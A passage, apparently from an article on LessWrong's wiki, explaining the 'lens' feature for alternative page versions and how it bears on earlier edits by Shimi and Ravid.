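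LessWrong partly addressed this with the "lens", an alternative version of a page that appears as a tab beside the original. In the discussion of the import, one commenter explained that people who know a subject often feel they could write a much better page than the existing one, but expect its author to fight the change. They can instead write a lens, which leaves the original alone and can replace it if readers like the lens more. The commenter also hoped lenses would make the wiki feel less like the work of a committee.

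A lens would have spared Shimi the worry about overwriting Ravid's description of category theory. But Ravid had asked for somebody to replace that description, and a lens would have kept the joke on the page for longer. Lenses are also meant for whole articles, not for small changes such as adding two links to History of Rationality, so the kind of editing Ravid did in 2021 is still visible mainly in the revision history.
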